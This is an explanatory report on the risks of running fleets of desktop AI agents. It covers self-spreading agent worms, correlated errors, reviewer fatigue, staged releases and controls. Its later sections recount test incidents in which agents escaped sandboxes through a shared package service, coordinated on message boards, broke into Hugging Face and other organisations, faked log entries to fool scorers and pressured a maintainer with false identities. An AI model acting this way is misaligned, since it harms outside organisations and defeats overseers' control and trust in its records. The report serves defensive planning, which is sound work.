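The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow compared with worms that repeat a fixed attack. It grew roughly linearly at first, whereas R = 2 would have produced doubling. That pace gives defenders time to isolate machines, but Guan and colleagues expect the worm to spread faster as models become faster. They left out features that would hide it, so its unusual connections and repeated use of stolen logins were easy to see. A criminal version would probably be harder to detect.

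In the main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of processors, so these runs also did not test whether the worm could set up its own model. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm may therefore spread more slowly than it did in the main runs if an attacker starts with a single suitable machine.

Worms outside the laboratory have already used agents' start-up settings. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 JavaScript packages in May 2026. It added itself to the settings of coding agents so that it would run again when a session started, then searched the disk for other projects to infect. It was conventional malware, with no model choosing its targets, but it hid in the same kind of place as AgentWorm.

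### What researchers have tested on desktop agents

None of these experiments measured a worm spreading between agents that work through the screen. AgentWorm and the cross-platform attacks involved agents connected to chat channels, the file-sharing study used assistants that read and wrote files, and the adaptive worm worked through terminals and network connections.

The closest work on desktop agents is *MIP against Agent* (2025), which studies images altered so that an agent that captures them in a screenshot takes an action the attacker chose, such as opening a malicious website. The paper notes that an infected agent could then post the image on social media, where other agents would see it and share it again. It calls this the first demonstration of a worm for such agents, but it describes only a possible way for the worm to spread and leaves systematic tests to future work.

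Each step in the spread of an instruction is plausible on a desktop, since agents that work through the screen sometimes follow planted instructions and can save a file or click "Send". The instruction is less certain to persist, because a basic agent that starts each task with an empty memory would lose it unless the agent had left a copy in a document it later reopened. In a pool of cloud desktops, the next agent to use the machine could also come across that document if nobody had cleaned the machine.

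A rough calculation suggests that an instruction's ability to spread depends heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5's rates in Anthropic's desktop test were 0.54% overall and about 7.5% in its one weak scenario. The calculation also uses two guesses: an agent that follows an instruction has a 50% chance of saving it and then a 50% chance of passing it on. With the overall rate, q is about 0.14%, and more than 700 agents would have to read each infected agent's output for the instruction to keep spreading. In the weak scenario, q is about 1.9% and 54 readers would be enough.

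Screen control might also help the second kind of worm. Guan and colleagues found that their worm struggled to gain administrator rights on Windows. This was partly because most of what models learn about administering Windows assumes a graphical interface, so the worm had to translate that knowledge into typed commands. A worm that could see the screen and click might use the knowledge directly, but it would need an open desktop session on each machine, and anyone at the screen could watch what it did.

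## Errors repeated across a fleet, and the limits of human review

Agents also do damage without an attacker, while carrying out ordinary requests from their own users. In a fleet, hundreds of agents may carry out the same request with the same model, so the company has to know how often an error happens and how many machines are likely to make it at once.

### Harm from ordinary requests

Two benchmarks measure this on agents that operate a Linux desktop through the screen, so their results apply more directly to desktop control than results from terminal agents.

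In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 90 tasks: 30 that look harmless out of context, 30 that are ambiguous, and 30 that are contradictory or impossible. In one ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guess from the names and run the one that deletes all the files. In another task, the user wants to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the agent also sends private notes from the same document.

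On average, the agents attempted the harmful action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. Part of this gap comes from a lack of skill. The small model Qwen2.5-7B tried in 84.4% of tasks but succeeded in only 21.1%, so a more capable model with the same judgement would do more damage. Telling the agent to consider safety and context helped some models a lot, cutting Claude Opus 4's rate of completed harm from 38.9% to 12.2%. But with the same prompt, o4-mini noted that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones and then set the insecure ones.

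The university's press release, *Blind Ambition* (Danelski, 2026), counts ten systems, though the paper lists nine. The release also mentions news reports from April that an agent running on Claude deleted a company's whole database in nine seconds.

The other benchmark, from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026), has 300 tasks with harmless instructions. In 159 of them, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing page or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, the harm comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords outside the company, although some of these tasks also involve malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of all 300 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48.0%.

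The rate of harm rose to 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the request into subtasks for Sonnet 4.5 to carry out. Ding and colleagues traced much of the increase to the division itself. On 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had usually refused, giving it the list of subtasks in place of the user's request raised the rate from 27.9% to 79.1%. An agent told only to type a user name cannot easily tell what the login is for. The planning model also blocked fewer tasks when it split them finely, 5 of 80 compared with 15 when it passed on each task whole. A controller that divides requests among device agents may well have the same weakness.

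Neither benchmark shows how often agents do harm in a normal working day. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out bad behaviour, the models date from 2025, and Ding and colleagues counted a task as harmful if any one of three runs caused harm.

The repeated runs are more informative about fleets. Opus 4.5 caused harm at least once on 144 tasks, and on 89 of those it did so in all three runs. If every run of every task had carried the same independent risk, only about two tasks would have led to harm all three times, so the failures depended much more on the task than on chance. Sonnet 4.5 also caused harm in all three runs on 79 of those 89 tasks. An instruction that misleads one agent will probably mislead many of its copies.

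### What 1,000 desktops do to a small error rate

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 0.1% of tasks, and 1,000 desktops each do one task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

On average, one desktop is harmed per round, and harm to more than five in the same round would be very rare. A company with a fleet of this size can expect such errors routinely, even though each desktop would average about 1,000 tasks between errors.

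If all 1,000 agents run the same model on the same instruction, then in the extreme case they all succeed or all fail together. The average is still one harmed desktop per round, but no desktops are harmed in 999 rounds out of 1,000, and all 1,000 are harmed in the remaining one. The table assumes one round per working day, 250 working days a year and 30 minutes to repair a desktop.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
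|---|---|---|
| Average number of desktops harmed per round | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any harm in a round | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number harmed when something goes wrong | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Repair time when something goes wrong | About 47 minutes | 500 hours |
| Chance of a year with no harm at all | Practically zero | 78% |

The shared failure is much harder to recover from. Five technicians would need two and a half working weeks to repair the desktops, and their own machines might also need repair. When one desktop fails, its user can borrow another or pass the work to a colleague, but neither is possible when all the desktops are down.

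The company also gets less warning when errors are shared. Independent errors would produce about 250 incidents a year, giving the support team practice and a reason to fix the cause. With shared errors, the most likely number of incidents in the first year is zero, so the company may conclude that the agents are safe and remove some of its checks.

### How much agents' errors overlap

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the overlap on 50 forecasting questions. Agents running the same model had an error correlation ρ of about 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always go wrong together. A common formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

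N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.5, so adding copies provides almost no extra protection against a shared mistake. The correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

These numbers come from forecasting, where the agents were often wrong, and rare harmful clicks could overlap more or less than forecasting errors do. Studies of other tasks also found shared errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs written by different agents, or in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more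 often than chance would explain. Using a second vendor therefore reduces the risk of a fleet-wide failure, but errors in the two halves of the fleet are still not independent.

Using agents from different vendors also does not protect against a mistake in the instruction. If a manager asks for all customer records older than two years to be deleted but meant ten, a good agent from any vendor will delete records that should have been kept.

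Shared errors are also hard to spot by comparing machines. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. An administrator who looks for a desktop that differs from the rest will not find one if all 1,000 have the same wrong setting.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

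The best-known recent example of a shared error came from security software, not an AI agent. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a new configuration file for Windows machines running Falcon, a security program that companies install on all their computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. Machines that loaded the file crashed, and many restarted and crashed again.

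CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had reached about 8.5 million devices. Microsoft said this was under 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to look it up. The new file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, which crashed Windows. The file had passed an automatic validator, but the validator wrongly assumed that the program would supply 21 values. The format had also gone through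 a stress test, and several earlier files had worked on customers' machines.

Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that were already crashing. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

A fleet of agents would probably not fail as uniformly, because a model can act differently on two identical desktops. But the agents may share an instruction, a desktop template and a set of tools. A fault in any of these can stay hidden through months of successful use, as the missing value did.

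### The load on reviewers

The obvious precaution is to have a person approve each risky action. Suppose 200 desktops each ask for six approvals an hour, and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. The work adds up to:

200 × 6 × 15 seconds = 18,000 seconds = 5 hours

The company needs five people reviewing requests continuously while the agents run. A single reviewer would have three seconds for each request.

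Reviewers may miss dangerous actions even if they spend 15 seconds on each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each request reaches 50 in under 13 minutes.

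The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting real files might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In a fleet, though, the desktops share that check, so a command it wrongly allows on one will probably get through on the others.

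Approval prompts sometimes omit what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to approve a click at certain screen coordinates would be even less informative.

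Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided on every action, while others first wrote rules for what the agent could do, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than without. Participants with rules had mostly chosen "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, since people also approve actions that look reasonable when the prompt appears.

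Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking a computer-use agent's work. In the first, ten of 12 completed attempts to work out the saving from an aquarium pass gave a wrong answer. The last study tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports something similar among 36 people overseeing coding agents. Participants ran tests and looked at the output, yet missed silent defects because they never made the one check that would have exposed them. They were about as confident on tasks where people usually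 missed the defect as on tasks where people usually found it.

A company with 200 desktops should therefore not rely on individual approvals as its main protection. People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans.

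### Releasing a task in stages

In a staged release, a task goes to a few machines first, and the company checks the result before sending it to more. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage. A new file now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits after each step to collect data and can withdraw the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files.

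Suppose a company has 1,000 desktops and sends a faulty task to 10, then 100, then the remaining 890. The task harms every machine it runs on, and the check after each of the first two stages catches the fault with probability c. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of the stages, the expected number of machines harmed is:

H = n₁ + (1 − c)n₂ + (1 − c)²n₃

With c = 0.9, this average is 10 + 10 + 8.9, or about 29 machines, compared with 1,000 if the task goes to all of them at once. There is a 90% chance that the damage stops at 10 machines, a 9% chance that it stops at 110, and a 1% chance that it reaches all 1,000.

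The formula assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the company runs the same test twice, a fault that gets past it once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the second check adds nothing, and the expected number rises to 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109, with a 10% chance of losing the whole fleet. Running CrowdStrike's validator again would not have revealed that it and the program were built for different numbers of values. Different checks are better, such as automatically comparing files after the first stage and calling the desktops' users after the second.

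Staged release does little against rare independent errors. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake, the first ten desktops will show no mistakes 99% of the time. But those errors harm only about one desktop per round, which the company can repair. Staged release works best against faults that affect every machine, which also do the most damage.

The early stages of a rollout are less informative for an agent than for a fixed file, because the agent may choose different steps on the eleventh desktop than it did on the first ten. For routine work, the company can have the agent write a script, test the script on the first ten machines and run it unchanged on the rest.

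### Harm that the early stages miss

If an agent deletes a spreadsheet that the accounts department opens only at the end of the month, nobody will notice the loss during a one-day wait between stages. The company could wait longer between stages for tasks that delete or overwrite files, or have the agent move files to a recycle bin that keeps them for more than a month.

A fault may also affect only a few unusual machines, such as those with an old version of the accounting program. If 1% of desktops are of this kind and the company picks the early machines at random, there is a 90% chance that the first ten include none of them, and still about a 33% chance that the first 110 include none. A fault missed this way would harm fewer of the remaining 890 machines than in the earlier example, but those machines might run the payroll. The company should therefore choose the early machines deliberately,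 to cover each type of desktop, language setting and level of access.

Harm is hardest to catch when nobody looks for it. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, includes tasks that an agent can complete while also doing something unsafe. A check that only confirms the invoice is in the accounting program will pass an agent that entered the invoice and then emailed the supplier's bank details to the wrong person. A useful check also lists the messages sent and the files, permissions and accounts changed, and compares them with what the task needed.

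Even a small first stage can damage folders that the whole company shares. The company should therefore run that stage with accounts that cannot change shared data, or on a copy of that data.

### Caps and second approval

A cap limits how much agents can do before somebody notices a problem. If the controller lets a new task start on no more than 50 desktops an hour, and a user reports a fault after two hours, the task has reached about 100 desktops instead of 1,000.

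It is safer for the cap to count the files, records or machines affected than the commands issued. An agent may need only one command to delete a database, so a limit of 100 commands an hour would not have prevented the nine-second deletion that Danelski mentions. The company also needs a cap for the whole fleet, because 1,000 agents that may each delete 20 files an hour can together delete 20,000. For work done by clicking, the file server or the accounting program is usually a better place to enforce the cap than the desktop, because it receives the actual request to delete something.

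A near miss at Anthropic shows why the number of affected machines matters. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which cloud systems run programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Even if the check had missed them, a cap of 50 pods an hour would have limited the damage.

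Caps also slow legitimate work. At 50 desktops an hour, an urgent security fix would take 20 hours to reach the whole fleet, so the company needs a way to exceed the cap. It can require a second person to approve each exception, along with any other command that affects the whole fleet.

There is little direct evidence on how well requiring a second approval works with agents. If two reviewers are no more attentive than Anthropic's testers and decide independently, at least one will catch a dangerous command 25% of the time (1 − 0.864²). They will do worse if the second assumes the first has already checked. Fleet-wide commands are rare, so reviewers can spend longer on each one. A company that has four a day can give each reviewer 15 minutes per command, or two hours of work a day between them.

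The reviewers also need better information than a prompt usually contains. Chen and colleagues recommend previews, dry runs and drafts where the task allows them. Before a fleet-wide deletion, for example, a dry run could list every machine and file the command would affect, without deleting anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. Each reviewer should see this material before learning what the other decided.

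A refusal also has to cover the result, not just one command. One person interviewed for that study had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. If two people refuse a fleet-wide deletion, the controller should also block that deletion if the agent splits it into 1,000 separate tasks. One person should, however, be able to order an emergency shutdown without a second approval, because waiting for a colleague could do more harm than an unnecessary stop.

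## Agents that reach other machines without being told to

When an agent makes a mistake, the damage usually starts on a machine or account that its user let it use. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing contacted each other even though OpenAI had separated their machines. Without being told to, they also got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

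OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, so the paper's counts are approximate.

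### The task and the isolation

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back secret text, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

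Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents separate from each other. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched software packages from outside and kept copies. All the sandboxes shared this service, and it became both a channel between them and a way out of them.

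The first signs appeared in May, during training, and were unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

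### The warning of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the shared service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something inside the research network was probing for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

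OpenAI's report does not give the reason for that advice. Part of the reason is probably that suspicious traffic has an innocent explanation during a hacking test, when the agents are supposed to be hacking something. OpenAI says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and it has since begun to define who may decide to stop such activity. A company with a fleet of desktop agents could face the same difficulty. If an agent's job is to install updates on 50 desktops, an alert that it has contacted all 50 looks like a false alarm.

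The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. This time, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They blocked the weaknesses they had found, removed a login that many sandboxes shared, and started a fresh copy of the service on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

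OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But security staff already had an alert two weeks before the breach, so this alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents.

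The fresh copy erased the old messages but did not undo what the research model had learned in training, part of which had taken place while the message board and the route to the internet were open. On 8 July, its agents found a new way to leave messages, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

### From one request to an attack

The main message board began that evening when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

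The agents also divided up the work, and in effect set up a controller that OpenAI had not installed. One agent with a large computing budget took over the first agent's research and issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into the practice program. Most did not submit the calculated flags right away, because they assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Many therefore looked for ways to deceive or alter the scoring system, and turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of how it worked. But OpenAI was not checking transcripts this way, so the agents could have got full marks without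 the attack by submitting the calculated flags.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details on a public page and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got data out of a Hugging Face server and then ran their own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and the outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after a new alert.

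That alert concerned a separate break-in, this time into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents in the research environment read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Starting such an attack and joining one appear to be very different steps. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% ever used the main board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Those agents had already gone looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% does not apply to agents in general. Still, a company whose agents mostly stay within bounds can't conclude that its fleet is safe, because one agent that opens a channel can involve many others that would not have opened it themselves.

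The incident also raises doubts about how reliable logs are. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agent had faked part of the record to show a different command from the one that ran. These were small tests, and the aim was to mislead the scoring system, not people. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs its own graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them, so the tampering reached some of the company's records.

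### What the sandboxes shared

A small graph shows why the walls made so little difference. Let A and B be two sandboxes, P the package service and W the web. In this graph, an arrow means that data or requests can pass from one point to the next. OpenAI's design had no arrow from A to B and none from A to W, but it had these:

A → P, so that an agent could request software

P → B, so that B could receive software in the same way

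P → W, so that the service could fetch packages from outside

The paths from A through the package service (P) to B and to the web (W) existed from the start. OpenAI relied on the service to pass on only packages. Once agents could leave messages in the service and make it fetch other things, A could reach both B and the web.

One service can link a very large number of machines. If 1,000 sandboxes each have one connection to P, every sandbox is linked to the other 999, which makes 499,500 pairs. Stronger isolation around A would not remove any of these paths. On 9 July, one agent broke out of its sandbox and took full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls then stopped it from reaching the internet directly, but it got there through the package service, which OpenAI had deliberately made available.

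Analysts should therefore judge isolation by what the machines share. For each shared service, they should check whether one machine can leave something there that another will read, and whether the service can reach places that the machine itself cannot. The table shows both checks for an office with 50 desktops.

| What the desktops share | Can one agent leave something for another? | Can it lead somewhere the desktop cannot go? |
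|---|---|---|
| A server that installs software | Yes, if agents can add files or see each other's requests | Yes, if it fetches software from the internet |
| A synchronised folder | Yes | Yes, if people outside the company can open it |
| A controller | Yes, through the results it passes on | Yes, to every machine it manages |
| A cloud desktop that agents use in turn | Yes, if files or settings remain after a task | Only if an earlier agent left a login or connection behind |
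| A public website that accepts posts | Yes | Yes, to anyone who reads it |

The machines need not be running at the same time. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Cleaning each desktop in a cloud pool is therefore not enough if the agents can still write to a service that nobody cleans.

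### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six, the earliest in April. The models had been looking for flags in simulated networks run by an outside testing company, Irregular. They were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

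In the first case, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's credentials to get further in. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

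The route to the internet was open, so Claude did not have to defeat any isolation. It got into the organisations by simple means, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it encounters a real system, because many of those runs may never have led it to one.

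### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' hacking filters turned off. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity.

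In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI's agents also found a way to communicate between separate runs. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that an agent deliberately published its own GitHub login so that others could use it. Later agents found and reused what it had left. AISI had isolated the agents from its other internal systems, and none tried to break out of its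 sandbox. They could communicate without doing so because they all had access to GitHub.

### Misaligned models, weak security or badly designed tests

The organisations explain these incidents differently. Anthropic considers its cases closer to a faulty test set-up than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Its strongest argument is that Claude was told in the prompt to attack, and was also told that nothing it could reach was on the real internet. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal.

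The set-up made the breaches possible, but it does not explain why one model stopped and another did not, since all three received the same false information. The unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 took the real company to be part of the challenge, but its description of the individual runs gives that reasoning for only two of the four.

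There is more evidence of misalignment in the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI uses that word. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. Such probing of the surrounding system became more common over one training run.

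Bad test design also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. AISI also found that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

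At OpenAI, many sandboxes shared one login, and staff let the June run continue. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its tests as they ran. Better security practice would have helped in both cases, but some of the flaws OpenAI's agents used were unknown to anyone else, so installing every available update would not have fixed them.

All three explanations have some support, and the companies have an interest in which one people accept. Anthropic's explanation puts less blame on its models, while OpenAI describes its incident as a rare combination of events. A company that uses agents can't retrain the model, and it will sometimes give an agent an impossible task by accident. But it has much more control over what its machines share and who is allowed to stop them.

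### How far the incidents apply to office desktops

These were mainly hacking tests, and the agents worked largely by typing commands. OpenAI's main model was an unreleased prototype. All three organisations had turned off at least some of the safeguards that customers normally get, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. The incidents therefore do not show how often an agent in an accounts department would reach other machines without being told to.

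In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding agent reduced the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these results. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the commercial safeguards, though they think the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

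Safeguards that make attacks a hundred times rarer may still not be enough for a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent facing an impossible task attacks another system 5% of the time without safeguards and 0.05% of the time with them. If 1,000 desktops each get one such task, the chance that at least one agent attacks is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the desktops share a service where that agent can leave messages, the other agents may do the same.

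The training examples are closer to office work than the hacking tests are. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet and another was publishing a post through a browser, and both looked for a way around an obstacle that a clerk would have reported to a manager. Like the agents in the hacking tests, they were working without the full commercial safeguards, but such obstacles are common in offices. An office agent might have to check an invoice against a contract in a folder it cannot open, on a desktop that shares a dozen services with the rest of the building.

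## Separating, tracing and stopping agents on many machines

A company can decide in advance which account each agent uses, what its desktop can connect to and who may stop the agent, even though it can't predict which agents will look for a way around an obstacle. Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft's pool of cloud desktops, has several of these decisions built in.

### Windows 365 for Agents, from checkout to reset

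The service became generally available in June 2026, after a public preview that Microsoft limited to the United States. In the same week, according to Microsoft's *What's new* (2026), administrators gained the ability to block agents on desktops that don't meet the company's security requirements. The description of the security design comes from Microsoft, partly from documentation written during the preview, and no independent test of the design appears to have been published.

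Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* divides each use of a desktop into five phases: prepare, acquire, connect, act and release. For example, the clerk's company might use the service to enter invoices.

In the prepare phase, an administrator creates a pool of Cloud PCs and chooses their size, region and image. The image is the saved copy of Windows and its programs from which every desktop starts, so a fault in it affects the whole pool. Each desktop joins the company's management service, which keeps agents off forgotten machines with unknown settings. The company can also add Defender, Microsoft's software for detecting attacks. Microsoft notes that Copilot Studio and two other agent products set up their Cloud PCs in their own portals, so a company that uses several of them has to check the setup in more than one place.

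The service then checks that the agent's identity may use that pool and reserves a desktop for it. According to Microsoft, this identity is separate from every human account, and agents never use a person's credentials. A marketing agent can't use a finance desktop unless an administrator has allowed it. The accounting program's log can also show the invoice agent's name instead of the clerk's. This addresses much of the identity confusion that Jones and colleagues found, in which services could not distinguish an agent's clicks from its user's.

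An agent with a separate identity can still have broad permissions. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes agents that work on behalf of users, with access the user delegates, from agents with their own access. An agent that acts for an administrator may have very broad access. Pool assignment also does not prevent an employee who is leaving for a competitor from asking an approved agent to copy the customer list.

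When the agent connects, Microsoft's login service issues a token, a digital pass that proves who has signed in. According to Microsoft's *Agent authentication model*, the token works only on the desktop that received it. Schemes of this kind usually rely on a secret key that stays on the machine and is needed each time the token is presented. This directly addresses the identity snowball, in which an attacker collects tickets on one machine and uses them to enter the next. An attacker who controls the desktop during the session can still use the token there. Microsoft makes the claim only for its own session tokens, so the cookie that keeps an agent signed in to a supplier's website may still work elsewhere if somebody copies it.

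In the act phase, the agent clicks, types and runs commands. Microsoft describes a list of permitted commands, protection for system processes and a record of what happens. It says a person can watch the screen and take over. The company can also add rules against sending out sensitive files. These controls should help against malware and crude data theft.

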